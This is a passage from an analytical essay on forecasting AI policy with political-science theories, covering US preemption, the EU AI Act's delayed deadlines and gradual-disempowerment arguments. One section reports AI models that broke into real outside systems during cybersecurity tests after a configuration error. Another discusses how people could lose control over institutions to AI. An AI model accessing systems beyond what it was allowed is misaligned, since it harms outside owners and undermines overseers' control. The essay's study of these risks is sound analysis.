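ACF does offer one prediction that the record could have contradicted. Its proponents expect opposing sides to negotiate an agreement mainly in a "hurting stalemate", when both find the status quo unacceptable and neither has another venue to turn to. Companies may well have found the growing set of state laws unacceptable. But supporters of stricter rules could still win in California or New York, so they had less reason to accept a weak federal deal. An ACF scholar could therefore have predicted in early 2025 that Congress would not settle the matter while states could still pass their own laws. Congress's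 failures in 2025 fit this prediction, and a compromise that year would have counted against it. However, the prediction is much easier to construct now than it would have been then.

Growing partisanship alone does not explain the votes. CSMaP found that Democratic and Republican states increasingly chose different technology topics in 2025, which fits what Jacobson and colleagues expected. But in July 2025 nearly every senator in both parties voted to remove the ten-year ban, so a forecast of a party-line vote would have been badly wrong. Republicans have also continued to disagree among themselves.

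### The EU AI Act and its moving dates

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and placed the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. According to Fudan University, the rise of generative AI during the negotiations made the issue of general-purpose models unavoidable, so legislators added obligations for them. The EU adopted the law in 2024, to take effect in stages over several years.

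In November 2025, before most of the high-risk rules applied, the Commission proposed to delay them. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation's main changes to the timetable are as follows.

| Obligation | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
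| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Two additional prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |

As of December 2026, the AI Act is partly in effect. Its original prohibitions have applied since February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the law will take full effect.

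ACF's distinction between the core of a policy and its secondary aspects helps describe this sequence. The law kept sorting uses by risk from the proposal through the amendment, while the dates moved by 12 and 16 months. Raposo (2026) thinks the law overregulates, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU only gained time. An ACF scholar could count her complaint as evidence that the core is intact.

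But a deadline can become part of the core if legislators keep moving it, because a duty that never takes effect doesn't constrain anyone. An analyst in 2028 might decide that the 2026 delay was the start of a major change. If the EU had instead abolished the high-risk rules in 2026, ACF scholars could have pointed to external events such as the 2024 European elections or the new American government's hostility to regulation. Those events happened anyway, so they can't explain why the EU delayed the rules rather than repealing them.

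The Act also fits PET awkwardly. As a first comprehensive law on a technology, it is a good candidate for a punctuation, but the Commission drafted it before public attention surged, and the institutions then took three years to adopt it. The surge affected the law's content more than whether there would be a law. PET's proponents could fairly reply that surges of attention often leave behind institutions and rules that last after interest fades, such as the rules for general-purpose models. In 2023, however, they would have found it harder to predict whether the surge would strengthen the law, delay it or divide its supporters.

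The EU's treatment of other demanding laws might have been a more useful guide to the delay itself. Before November 2025, the EU had postponed parts of its medical device rules and its law on products linked to deforestation. In 2024, an analyst could have estimated the chance that the high-risk rules would start on time by counting how many such laws had been postponed and how many had taken effect on schedule, without using any of the three theories. The two examples here are not enough to give a base rate.

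Diffusion researchers would ask whether other governments copy the Act. Supporters hoped for a "Brussels effect", in which EU rules become a global standard. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) contrasts this with the view that the Act is one approach among several, from which governments can learn as they go. The delay helps distinguish some of the mechanisms, because governments could imitate the EU for its prestige now, but those that want to learn from results will have little evidence about the high-risk rules before 2028. If several governments passed similar laws in 2027, that would therefore suggest imitation or pressure rather than learning, unless a shared event had prompted them all.

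### Break-ins, attacks and a Senate draft

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that draws attention to a problem, and several occurred in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

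Attacks by people using AI agents then increased in the autumn. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 5 December, the FBI warned that such attacks were targeting critical infrastructure worldwide.

In ACF terms, the accidents in testing are internal events. The attacks are harder to place, because they may belong to the cybersecurity subsystem and so count as external to AI policy. Either way, an ACF scholar would have said that major change had become possible, but not that it would follow. A PET scholar would have expected more attention first, then perhaps legislation after a delay. A diffusion researcher might have expected several governments to respond at about the same time, which could later look like copying.

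The clearest legislative response so far came from the US Senate. On 14 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of other AI bills.

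It is unclear whether the incidents explain the difference between the House and Senate drafts. The House draft of June relied on audits, while the Senate draft, which followed the summer's disclosures, included a power to stop a release. But different people wrote the two drafts, and Congress was already working on a federal standard before the first disclosure. Separating the effect of the incidents from that earlier work would require knowing what the Senate negotiators wanted in July. An interview or an early version of the text could settle this better than any of the theories.

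The agencies responded to the attacks more modestly, with warnings and advice. The British centre said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen. That presents the attacks as a familiar problem with a familiar remedy, which may weaken the case for new rules on AI models. This choice of image matters in PET, but an advocate couldn't have used the theory in July to predict whether officials would describe the autumn's attacks as a failure of AI regulation or of ordinary computer security.

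The lack of a quick law does not count against the theories either, given how long Congress took to act on crime and Social Security. If the Senate draft becomes law, analysts can point as usual to a shock, a burst of attention, and an issue that reached the top of national politics, and if it fails, they can blame veto players and friction. It would count against PET, however, if hearings, news coverage and public concern about AI safety failed to rise after the break-ins, because focusing events are supposed to raise attention.

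### Forecasts with a date on them

Forecasts published before the outcome avoid the problem of hindsight, but few about AI policy are precise enough to score. Parinandi and colleagues called it "uncontroversial to assume" that the US government would adopt a comprehensive AI strategy in some form "in the years to come". They set no deadline and didn't say what would count as a strategy, so their forecast can't be proved wrong.

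Jacobson and colleagues made a riskier claim, that opportunities for bipartisan work were narrowing. The journal accepted the final version of their article in September 2025, so events in 2026 are a fair test of that claim. The results are mixed so far. A Republican and a Democrat wrote the June draft together, which shows that cooperation was still possible, but other Democrats quickly rejected it. Jacobson and colleagues gave no number, such as the share of AI laws that would pass with bipartisan support, so readers can reasonably disagree about whether they were right.

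CSMaP's review of 2025 includes predictions about what states would do in 2026, which can be checked against the laws passed that year. Brennen's midyear count already provides some of the evidence. But these predictions, like those Le and colleagues made with language models, won't show whether ACF, PET or diffusion research improves forecasts unless someone also recorded what those theories implied would happen.

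There is still time to do this for preemption. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse. An ACF scholar could predict, with a stated probability, that Congress will not override state AI laws as long as supporters of stricter rules can still win in the states. The scholar would also have to say now whether the summer's break-ins were a large enough shock to change the forecast. Otherwise, if Congress did override those laws, the scholar could use the break-ins to explain why the forecast was wrong.

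## Do structural risks break the theories' assumptions?

The AI bills and incidents of the past three years gave legislators something specific to act on, such as a large model, a hiring tool or a break-in, but structural risks may not. Political scientists developed the three theories on subjects that mostly had specialists, organised opponents and visible accidents, so forecasts based on the theories could be wrong for a problem that lacks them. Gradual disempowerment is a demanding test because it could happen without anyone identifiable to blame or a specific date on which it occurred.

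### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for a machine-learning conference, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
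2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need human work. A government that relies on wage taxes, soldiers and clerks has a practical reason to keep its citizens educated and willing to cooperate.
3. As AI replaces human work, this need weakens. Deliberate choices also lose force, since a strike achieves little if software can do the strikers' jobs.
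4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to others. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them.
6. If all these systems drift in the same direction, people could end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

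The argument depends heavily on its second step. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well for two or three centuries because they needed them. Historians also explain the rise of democracy in other ways. If people's rights rest mainly on shared beliefs or past political struggles, those rights might outlast the need for workers.

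A post on the Alignment Forum, *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income they produce goes to the owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax those wages. The owners would also remain the main customers for culture, so they could refuse to pay for what harms them. Most people might still lose power, but the post concludes that a small group would keep it. It considers scenarios in which everyone loses power, even though AI systems do what people intend, about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

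Duvenaud replies that owners can lose control too. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once held absolute power became figureheads. A few people who own a vast machine economy but neither run nor understand it might likewise find that nobody respects their property rights. The analogy is loose, because the aristocrats lost out to other people with their own ambitions, and it is unclear whether AI systems would have any. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how people would lose even a small permanent income.

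This disagreement matters for forecasting policy. Concentrated power would create identifiable winners and losers, whom an ACF scholar could sort into coalitions. It is much less clear who would oppose whom if everyone loses influence slowly.

The post also suggests that governments can deal with these problems as they emerge, when people will understand them better and have powerful AI to help. This is a forecast about policy, and PET gives some reason to doubt it. Congress took until 1950 to reform Social Security, even though the people involved already understood pensions.

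Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, is more confident that people would react. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out protest, conflict and the differences between countries, so people appear passive. In his view, the expectation of very powerful AI could disrupt society before the AI arrives, much as depositors who expect a bank to fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. He cites the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who broke threshing machines in the 1830s. These examples support his claim that people resist. Resistance makes the outcome harder to predict but does not make it safe, because, as he concedes, the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

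### A problem without a department

ACF and PET both start from the policy subsystem, but no single subsystem covers gradual disempowerment as a whole. Labour ministries deal with jobs, competition authorities with dominant companies, media regulators with platforms, and constitutional committees with the state's own powers.

Work published in 2026 has begun to name policies and, more vaguely, actors. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) suggests benefits that workers keep when they change employers, and collective bargaining over the software that manages workers. It also proposes sunset clauses that automatically shut down AI systems a government introduced for an emergency, and review boards that could withdraw permission for those systems. These are recognisable proposals, but they belong to at least two subsystems whose members rarely meet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate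 Military AI Risks* (2026) covers only the armed forces, a much better defined topic, but still calls for exploratory research to establish what disempowerment means in that setting.

Jedlička imagines a bloc of AI entrepreneurs and the workers and firms that depend on them, opposed by a bloc of people who have lost jobs or autonomy. These blocs may form, but an advocate can't yet look up their members or ask them what they believe about a particular clause.

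The assumption of a bounded subsystem therefore fails for the whole problem but often holds for its parts. An analyst can't list the veto players for "gradual disempowerment", but can list them for the Continuity Bill. If the fifth step of the argument is right, though, the parts affect one another. A labour ministry could require departments to keep trained staff while the finance ministry rewards departments that cut their wage bills. An ACF study of either ministry's subsystem alone could correctly forecast that ministry's decision but miss the combined result.

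### Can the people who lose organise?

Political scientists have studied problems with few organised supporters. Peter May's *Reconsidering Policy Design* (1991) describes a continuum from policies with publics to policies without them. A public is a set of groups that care about an issue and follow what the government does about it. Farm subsidies have an obvious public, but preparing for a rare earthquake has much less of one because the people it would save don't know that it would save them.

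Structural AI risks fall at several points on this continuum. People who expect to lose a particular job can organise. Hollywood's writers, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on AI. Jedlička notes that the workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier victims of automation. But suppose a law firm stops hiring juniors because software can do their work. Nobody loses a job, and the students the firm would have hired five years later can't tell that they were the ones affected. If many professions do the same, a country could run short of experienced people without any group having had a clear grievance.

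The lack of a public also limits what we can learn from existing evidence. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues found their 98 lobbying issues by interviewing lobbyists, so an issue that no lobbyist was working on could not enter the sample. Policy probably changes less often on problems without organised advocates, but nobody has measured how often it does.

This problem affects diffusion research less, because a government can copy a law even if few of its own citizens asked for it, though some government has to pass the law first.

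### Creeping crises and the antibiotics record

Under PET, attention rises before policy changes, but a slow problem may produce neither a focusing event nor a clearly worsening indicator. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) defines a creeping crisis as a threat to shared values or essential systems that builds up over time. Smaller events foreshadow it, attention to it comes and goes, and authorities only partly address it. This definition separates the size of the threat from the attention it receives, which people easily confuse.

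Attention can come late and for reasons largely unrelated to the size of the threat. The Reagan administration began to treat AIDS as a full-blown health crisis after the film star Rock Hudson died of it in 1985, by which time it had been killing Americans for years. Dutch experts had long warned about organised crime, but politicians called for a broad response only after a gang murdered a lawyer in Amsterdam in 2019. In both cases a creeping crisis eventually produced a focusing event, so the slow development of a crisis doesn't alone contradict PET.

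The event may also draw attention to the wrong thing. Boin and colleagues point out that after authorities successfully treat a symptom, attention may fade and the underlying threat may grow again. If an automated benefits office fails, a minister can have the software repaired within weeks. The repair might even make the ministry more dependent on the software, because staff and claimants would trust it more.

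*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a loop in which outrage over visible but minor issues makes human deliberation look slow and wasteful, so institutions delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge AI decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. In PET, limited attention delays the response to a problem, but in this loop it also makes the problem worse. The loop is speculative, but researchers could test parts of it now, for instance by checking whether officials who rely on AI advice become worse at spotting its mistakes.

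Structural risks also have weak indicators. Governments publish statistics on crime and budget deficits, but there is no agreed measure of how much influence people have over their institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that small losses of human control over military systems might go unnoticed until people have given up authority. Duvenaud has pointed to a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much agency people are losing. Even a good index might get little attention, as the rising crime rate of the 1960s did at first.

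The idea can still spread without an event. In October 2026 it reached national news when CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. As the title suggests, most readers were probably new to the idea.

Antibiotic resistance, which Boin and colleagues list as a creeping crisis, shows how long the gap between warning and action can be. It is a structural problem because each prescription or dose in animal feed can seem reasonable, but together they breed resistant bacteria. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned about resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture. In 1969 a British committee under Michael Swann recommended that farmers stop using medically important antibiotics to make animals grow faster. Sweden banned all antibiotic growth promoters in 1986. The European Union completed its ban in 2006, 37 years after Swann's report, and the UN General Assembly held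 its first high-level meeting on resistance in 2016.

Governments did act on this slow problem, but piecemeal. The bans came through farm regulation and dealt with one cause, while doctors continued to overprescribe. The main victims were future patients, who could not have known they would catch a resistant infection, and they did not lead the campaign. In Sweden, the farmers' federation asked for the ban because it feared losing consumers' trust. A forecaster who looked only for organised victims would have missed this pressure for a ban.

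The comparison with antibiotic resistance probably makes the prospects for AI policy look better than they are. Laboratories can measure resistance, but structural AI risks are harder to measure, and AI companies can lobby against regulation. An AI measure that took 37 years would also be of little use if AI replaces much human work within ten years.

### When the technology changes the coalitions

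In the ACF, technological change usually counts as an external event. Schmid, Sewerin and Schmidt (2019), in *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback*, argue that this is often wrong because policy produces much of that change. They collected 3,387 newspaper articles on German energy policy from three parliamentary terms between 1983 and 2013, and recorded which of 288 actors spoke in favour of fossil fuels, nuclear power or renewables.

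The coalition for renewables was small in the first term but the largest by the third. Schmid and colleagues found that actors had moved in four ways, and traced an example of each to earlier policy.

| Movement | Example | What policy had done |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | New firms such as the electricity supplier Naturstrom joined the renewables coalition | Subsidies created a market |
| Disappearance | Siemens, which had built all 17 of Germany's nuclear plants, left the nuclear business in 2011 | The phase-out shrank its home market |
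| Dissociation | The Social Democrats turned against nuclear power | Nuclear plants, built with state aid, competed with the coal industry that the party supported |
| Association | The Conservatives came to support renewables | Subsidised growth lowered costs and created jobs |

The Social Democrats had begun to shift their position before Chernobyl, and the Conservatives before Fukushima. A forecaster might have noticed both shifts earlier by following costs, jobs and installed capacity than by waiting for a shock. Renewable capacity rose from 7 gigawatts in 2000 to 85 in 2015, after a law guaranteed producers a price.

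Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say how much of the change came from technology and how much from accidents, public opinion or party politics. They also measured what actors said but not whether allies coordinated, and the three groups overlapped a good deal. They chose Germany as an extreme case because policy had changed the technology so much there. The study is therefore better evidence that this process can happen than that it usually does.

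This could well happen with AI. Governments buy AI systems, approve data centres and decide what companies may do with data, and these decisions affect which firms grow and how many other businesses depend on them. Those businesses then have a reason to oppose limits on AI. Meanwhile, a union loses members and income as employers automate, much as the nuclear coalition lost Siemens, so in ACF terms the harm would weaken the coalition that opposes it.

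This would make PET's advice to keep a text ready for a rare opening much less reassuring. Suppose the Continuity Bill has a 5% chance of passing each year. If that stays constant, the bill has a 40% chance of passing within ten years. But if its supporters lose strength as ministries automate, so that the yearly chance falls by a fifth each year, the chance of it passing within ten years is only about 20%, and never exceeds about 22% however long they wait.

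The process can also work in the bill's favour. If it passed, ministries would employ and train people whose jobs depended on it, and those people would defend it, as German wind and solar firms defended their subsidies. An early, fairly weak law could therefore have more effect than its provisions alone would.

### Which rules will still hold in ten years?

ACF's founders advised scholars to study a policy over a decade or more, because coalitions need that long to learn and to see whether a programme works. ChatGPT was released only four years ago, so a ten-year study that began then would end in 2032. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to something like a country of geniuses in a data centre. Amodei has an interest in how people see his company's products,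 but AI's recent progress makes his point hard to dismiss.

Fast technological change doesn't necessarily speed up politics. Elections, budgets and court cases have their own timetables, and the German coalitions took decades to change even while solar power was growing exponentially. If AI coalitions also change slowly, the ten-year view is still right, but researchers may learn its lessons too late to use them. If they change as quickly as the technology, the forecast that allies will stay the same for a decade will be wrong. American conservatives have joined the campaign for stricter AI rules, which suggests faster change, although this is one example from a young field. Researchers can get some evidence before 2032, because labour and competition policy already have decades of coalition history.

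A deeper problem is that gradual disempowerment would change the basic rules of politics, which all three theories treat as fixed while policy is made. In ACF, a country's constitutional structure is one of the things that hardly change within a decade. PET's estimates of friction come from particular institutions, and diffusion models assume that a state's past behaviour is a guide to its future behaviour.

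In Duvenaud's account, politicians would at first use AI advisers to serve voters better, but would gradually come to relay the advisers' decisions. Voters afraid for their jobs would elect candidates who promised to slow automation, but those candidates would lack workable policies because their country had to compete with others. If 30% or 40% of people had no work and plenty of time to protest, governments might restrict protest to keep order, and would no longer need people to move about freely to get to work. A coalition's supporters would then have much less influence.

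Wiblin challenged Duvenaud's account by suggesting that citizens with more time than ever, and AI to help them campaign, might become more powerful instead of less. Duvenaud thinks governments would crack down for this very reason, but his argument doesn't rule out that a government might give in instead. Jedlička expects countries to differ, with the European Union perhaps better able to cushion job losses because of its traditions of worker protection and social security.

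For now the assumption holds reasonably well. In most democracies, elections still change governments, courts still overrule them, and tax revenue still depends heavily on wages. The theories are therefore more useful for forecasting the laws of the next few years than for forecasting politics after most work is automated. Those early laws may also matter most if people's bargaining power is going to decline.

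### Reaching government in parts

There is a good case that structural risks don't need a subsystem of their own. A labour committee can worry about layoffs without believing in gradual disempowerment, and a competition court can strike down an exclusive contract without considering the future of humanity. Each already has authority, staff and organised interests around it. If structural risks reach government as separate problems like these, the theories' assumptions hold within each subsystem.

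Some measures fit this description.

| Problem | Measure | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that announce mass layoffs whether automation was a cause | Officials get data | Employers' reasons to automate |
| Market concentration | In September 2025 a US judge barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine and its Gemini AI app | Rivals can reach more users | The cost of chips and data centres, which few firms can afford |
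| Institutions' dependence on AI | The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, from December 2027 for uses such as hiring | Someone must be able to override the system | Whether the organisation could manage without it |
| Personal dependence on AI | A 2025 California law requires companion chatbots to remind users known to be minors to take breaks | Children get a warning | The profit in keeping users talking |

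The New York question about layoffs measures a symptom. It could still be useful because it begins to supply the kind of indicator that structural risks lack, but employers have little reason to volunteer that they replaced people with software. The California law also treats a symptom. The EU's oversight rule goes somewhat further because it requires a person who understands the system and can stop it. But that person may be the only one left in the office who knows how to do the work, and the rule applies to one system at a time.

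The Google ruling comes closest to a structural remedy because it changes the conditions under which all companies compete. It also shows that an existing subsystem can extend to AI without a new AI law. The Justice Department sued over internet search in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and the judge extended the remedy to AI apps because they had become possible rivals to search. But the ruling binds only one company, and it doesn't address a market in which several large firms replace workers at the same time.

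Another New York law comes closest to the Continuity Bill. In December 2024 the state began to require its agencies to disclose how they use automated decision systems, and protected state employees from losing hours or duties to AI. State employees are a public in May's sense, a defined group with strong unions. The law slows one of the processes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since a government that keeps its staff still depends on people. But its labour provisions protect employees' jobs rather than the state's ability to do without the software, so an agency could comply and still let its staff forget how to do the work.

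Proposals from people who worry about advanced AI have mostly been modest as well. Amodei writes that safety advocates, including his own company, have concentrated on transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on jobs. He says these steps keep options open or prepare for a faster response later, but are not enough.

The opposing case is right about how structural risks reach government, but less convincing about how government then handles them. Existing subsystems tend to redefine a problem in terms they already use, so they treat a loss of human influence as a layoff, an unfair contract or a defective product. This gives advocates allies and legal powers they would otherwise lack. It also means a forecaster could correctly predict several new laws on AI and jobs while the state became steadily less able to function without AI.

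## What can the theories tell someone choosing actors and venues?

An organisation working on structural AI risks through existing subsystems still has to decide which officials to approach and which institution to work in. Several scholars who developed the theories have written advice for people in this position. The advice is more modest than many advocates might expect, and some parts are much better supported than others.

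### What policy scholars advise

Weible, Heikkila and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and influencing the policy process*, recommend that people who want to influence a subsystem develop deep knowledge, build networks and participate for a long time. They treat success as "a matter of odds", which people can improve by consistently doing all three. Paul Sabatier was a co-author, and the advice to stay involved for years fits the ACF view that policy takes a decade or more to understand.

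An organisation with four policy staff could probably follow this advice in only two subsystems, because learning who matters in one, earning their trust and staying long enough to use it could easily occupy two people. The staff could cover labour policy and public administration well, for example, but if they added competition and media policy they would cover all four badly. The advice doesn't help them choose subsystems, or estimate whether ten years of work would raise a bill's chance of passing from 3% to 4% or from 3% to 30%.

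Christopher Weible and Paul Cairney later edited *Practical Lessons from Policy Theories*, in which specialists draw advice from eight approaches. ACF and PET each have a chapter, but diffusion research does not. In the opening chapter, *Purposes and paths in drawing practical lessons from policy theories*, Weible and Cairney (2022) complain that scholars "often assume, rather than demonstrate" that policy process research adds up to cumulative knowledge. According to Taffoni's (2022) review, they think theories should help people think critically and see policy from different perspectives, not just tell them how to influence it.

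In *Tips for policy success*, Cairney writes that none of the theories provides a "blueprint" for action, because scholars designed them mainly to study policymaking. He still thinks newcomers can improve their chances by identifying the right policymakers, the venues they work in and the rules of each venue.

Cairney's later work on public health covers a problem much like structural AI risk. Supporters of an approach called Health in All Policies want every part of government to consider how its decisions affect health, since much ill health has social causes that no health ministry controls. Researchers have used policy theories to advise these supporters to present ill health as a social problem, build alliances, and support policy entrepreneurs, who promote a proposal and exploit a policy window when one opens. Cairney (2023), in *Why Should Health Researchers Use Policy Theories?*,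 adds a warning to each piece of advice. Changing how people see a problem can take decades, if it happens at all. Alliances would have to work across a huge number of subsystems. Kingdon compared entrepreneurs to surfers waiting for a big wave, which suggests that their surroundings matter more than their skill.

Cairney also warns against relying on evidence alone. More research can reduce uncertainty about the facts, but people may still interpret them differently. Another study of how much work ministries have handed to AI would not settle whether that is a problem. If the organisation can afford one more employee, someone who can make the case to finance officials may be more useful than another researcher.

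### Four uses that hold up

The safest use of the theories is to list everyone with authority over a decision. This requires no forecast, and the organisation can check the list against the law and with a few telephone calls. Even experienced campaigners can misjudge who has that authority. *Assessing Advocacy*, by Ivan Barkhorn, Nathan Huttner and Jason Blau in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes the Western Energy Project, which led a coalition to limit oil shale leasing in the western United States. When the project assessed its campaign against a set of conditions for success, it realised that the insiders it was courting didn't have the authority to make the change it wanted.

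Simplified versions of a theory can mislead people making such a list. *Pathways for Change* describes ACF's coalitions as individuals and organisations "outside of government", although it also suggests working with sympathetic people in power. In ACF itself, legislators and agency staff can be full members of a coalition. An advocate who took the guide's definition literally might try to persuade a friendly official who could already be helping to plan the campaign.

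The organisation can also check whether a necessary condition is missing. Suppose the Continuity Bill needs the consent of five bodies, and each is 70% likely to agree, independently of the others. The chance that all five agree is 0.7^5, or about 17%. Learning that one body will certainly agree raises this only to 24%, but learning that one will certainly refuse lowers it to zero. Reliable evidence that one body will refuse can therefore be more useful than evidence that several will agree.

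Some necessary conditions are more trustworthy than others. If the constitution requires a second chamber to approve the bill, the organisation can rely on that. Scholars inferred other conditions from past cases, and later cases may contradict them. For example, ACF originally required an external shock for major policy change, but researchers then found major changes without one. Under PET, a punctuation needs a place on the national agenda, so there is good reason to expect no sudden national reform while an issue remains obscure. Gradual change or a quiet decision by a regulator is still possible.

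It is also sensible to expect no change by default, since policy stayed the same on most issues in the study of Washington lobbying. Before starting a campaign, the organisation should therefore ask what it would gain if the law stayed the same. A campaign that would still produce better data on ministries' staffing and three new allies in the civil service would be easier to justify than one whose only possible benefit was a new law.

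Finally, advocates should prepare proposals before attention arrives, because policymakers' attention often moves on before anyone can develop a feasible solution, as Cairney notes. Suppose a scandal would hold a parliament's attention for six months, but drafting a bill, estimating its cost and agreeing it with allies takes nine. A bill begun on the day of the scandal would be three months late. Steven Teles, a political scientist, makes a similar point in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. He compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, because luck mostly decides when a chance comes, but an unprepared advocate will miss it.

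The evidence for preparing early is weaker than the advice suggests. Scholars can easily find prepared proposals that became law, but they rarely hear about drafts that nobody used. Nohrstedt's research also suggests that governments often improvise after a shock. Still, a draft may take only a few months of one person's time, so it can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to be used. A text about AI would need revising at least once a year. *Pathways for Change* counts elections and budget cycles among the predictable policy windows, so the organisation can have its draft ready for those dates without knowing whether anyone will want it.

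### Dates, winners and directions

None of the three theories gives grounds for predicting the date of a change. McConnell (2021), in *Synthesising models, theories and frameworks for public policy*, writes that he can't think of any academic theory that would let someone guarantee a new road tunnel in exactly three years. He suggests treating theories as "tendencies rather than iron laws".

The organisation should therefore reject a plan that works only if a policy window opens in 2028. It could hire a lobbyist for a year because an election is due, but not on the assumption that a major reform must be close because the last one was five years ago.

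Predicting which coalition will win is no safer, because ACF has no formula for combining a coalition's resources, and money was a poor predictor in the Washington study. A list of features that successful campaigns share wouldn't solve this problem. McConnell cites research that found six patterns in successful policy projects, such as a well-defined problem, and notes that such features make success more likely without guaranteeing it. To estimate how much more likely they make it, researchers would also need to know how often failed projects had them.

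People hoping for a change can easily overlook which direction it might take. A burst of concern about failing public services could help the Continuity Bill, but it could also persuade a government to automate faster. The size of the change is equally uncertain, because the same burst could produce a new agency or a page of voluntary guidance. Advocates who want to draw more attention to an issue should first consider who else would benefit from that attention.

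### When a wider venue makes things worse

E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist whose work influenced PET, suggested in 1960 that the weaker side in a dispute can gain by drawing in more people. Many advocates follow this logic. If a ministry ignores them, they go to parliament, and if parliament ignores them, they go to voters or an international body.

European immigration policy shows the risk of doing this automatically. Guiraudon (2000), in *European Integration and Migration Policy*, describes how governments have increasingly made migration and asylum policy in European forums since the early 1980s. In a 1999 version of the paper, Guiraudon calls these forums largely intergovernmental and secretive, with EU institutions playing only a minor role. Officials who wanted stricter controls faced resistance at home from high courts, other ministries and organisations that helped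 migrants. Cooperating with other governments let them avoid scrutiny by judges, shut out their domestic opponents and gain the help of transit countries and transport companies.

Baumgartner and colleagues conclude from Guiraudon's research on France, Germany and the Netherlands that a group that loses in a narrow venue may lose again in a wider one, which "could invite even bigger losses". When immigrants' rights organisations won in national courts, their opponents could weaken those victories by turning to the European level. Taking the debate to a larger audience, such as voters in an election, did not necessarily help the disadvantaged side either.

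Moving to another venue can also help the weaker side. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research on women's and environmental groups that took cases to the European Court of Justice. The side that a venue favours can change. *The Development of the EU Asylum Policy* (Kaunert and Leonard, 2012) found that broader changes to the EU's venues had made more restrictive asylum measures less likely. An advocate who relied on Guiraudon's description in 2012 might have avoided a venue that had become more favourable.

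Before moving an issue to a new venue, the organisation should find out who could take part there but can't take part now. It should also check whether a decision there would bind the places where it is already winning. In the United States, for example, supporters of stricter AI rules put the state laws they have won at risk when they ask Congress to act.

### A national bill or a state bill?

Suppose the organisation can work on a national Continuity Bill or on a similar bill in one state, but doesn't have enough staff for both. It thinks the national bill would do 100 units of good and has a 3% chance of passing, while the state bill would do 10 units and has a 15% chance. To keep the example simple, assume that neither bill would pass without the organisation, so each chance is also the difference its work would make. The two campaigns would take the same amount of work. Then

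expected value = chance of passing × value

The national bill has an expected value of 0.03 × 100 = 3 and the state bill has one of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so the national bill looks twice as good.

However, nobody can estimate such chances precisely. If each true chance could be anywhere from a third of its estimate to three times it, the national bill is worth between 1 and 9, and the state bill between 0.5 and 4.5. These ranges overlap a lot, so the ranking is unreliable. The table shows which bill is better for each combination of low, middle and high estimates.

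| | State chance 5% (worth 0.5) | State chance 15% (worth 1.5) | State chance 45% (worth 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chance 1% (worth 1) | National | State | State |
| National chance 3% (worth 3) | National | National | State |
| National chance 9% (worth 9) | National | National | National |

The state bill is better in three of the nine combinations. If the organisation had to decide today and considered all nine equally likely, the national bill would still be the better choice, averaging about 4.3 compared with 2.2 for the state bill. If the organisation could learn the true chances before choosing, its average would rise to about 4.9. Perfect information would therefore be worth roughly an eighth of the campaign's effort, and real information somewhat less. A few weeks of research would be worthwhile, but a year probably would not.

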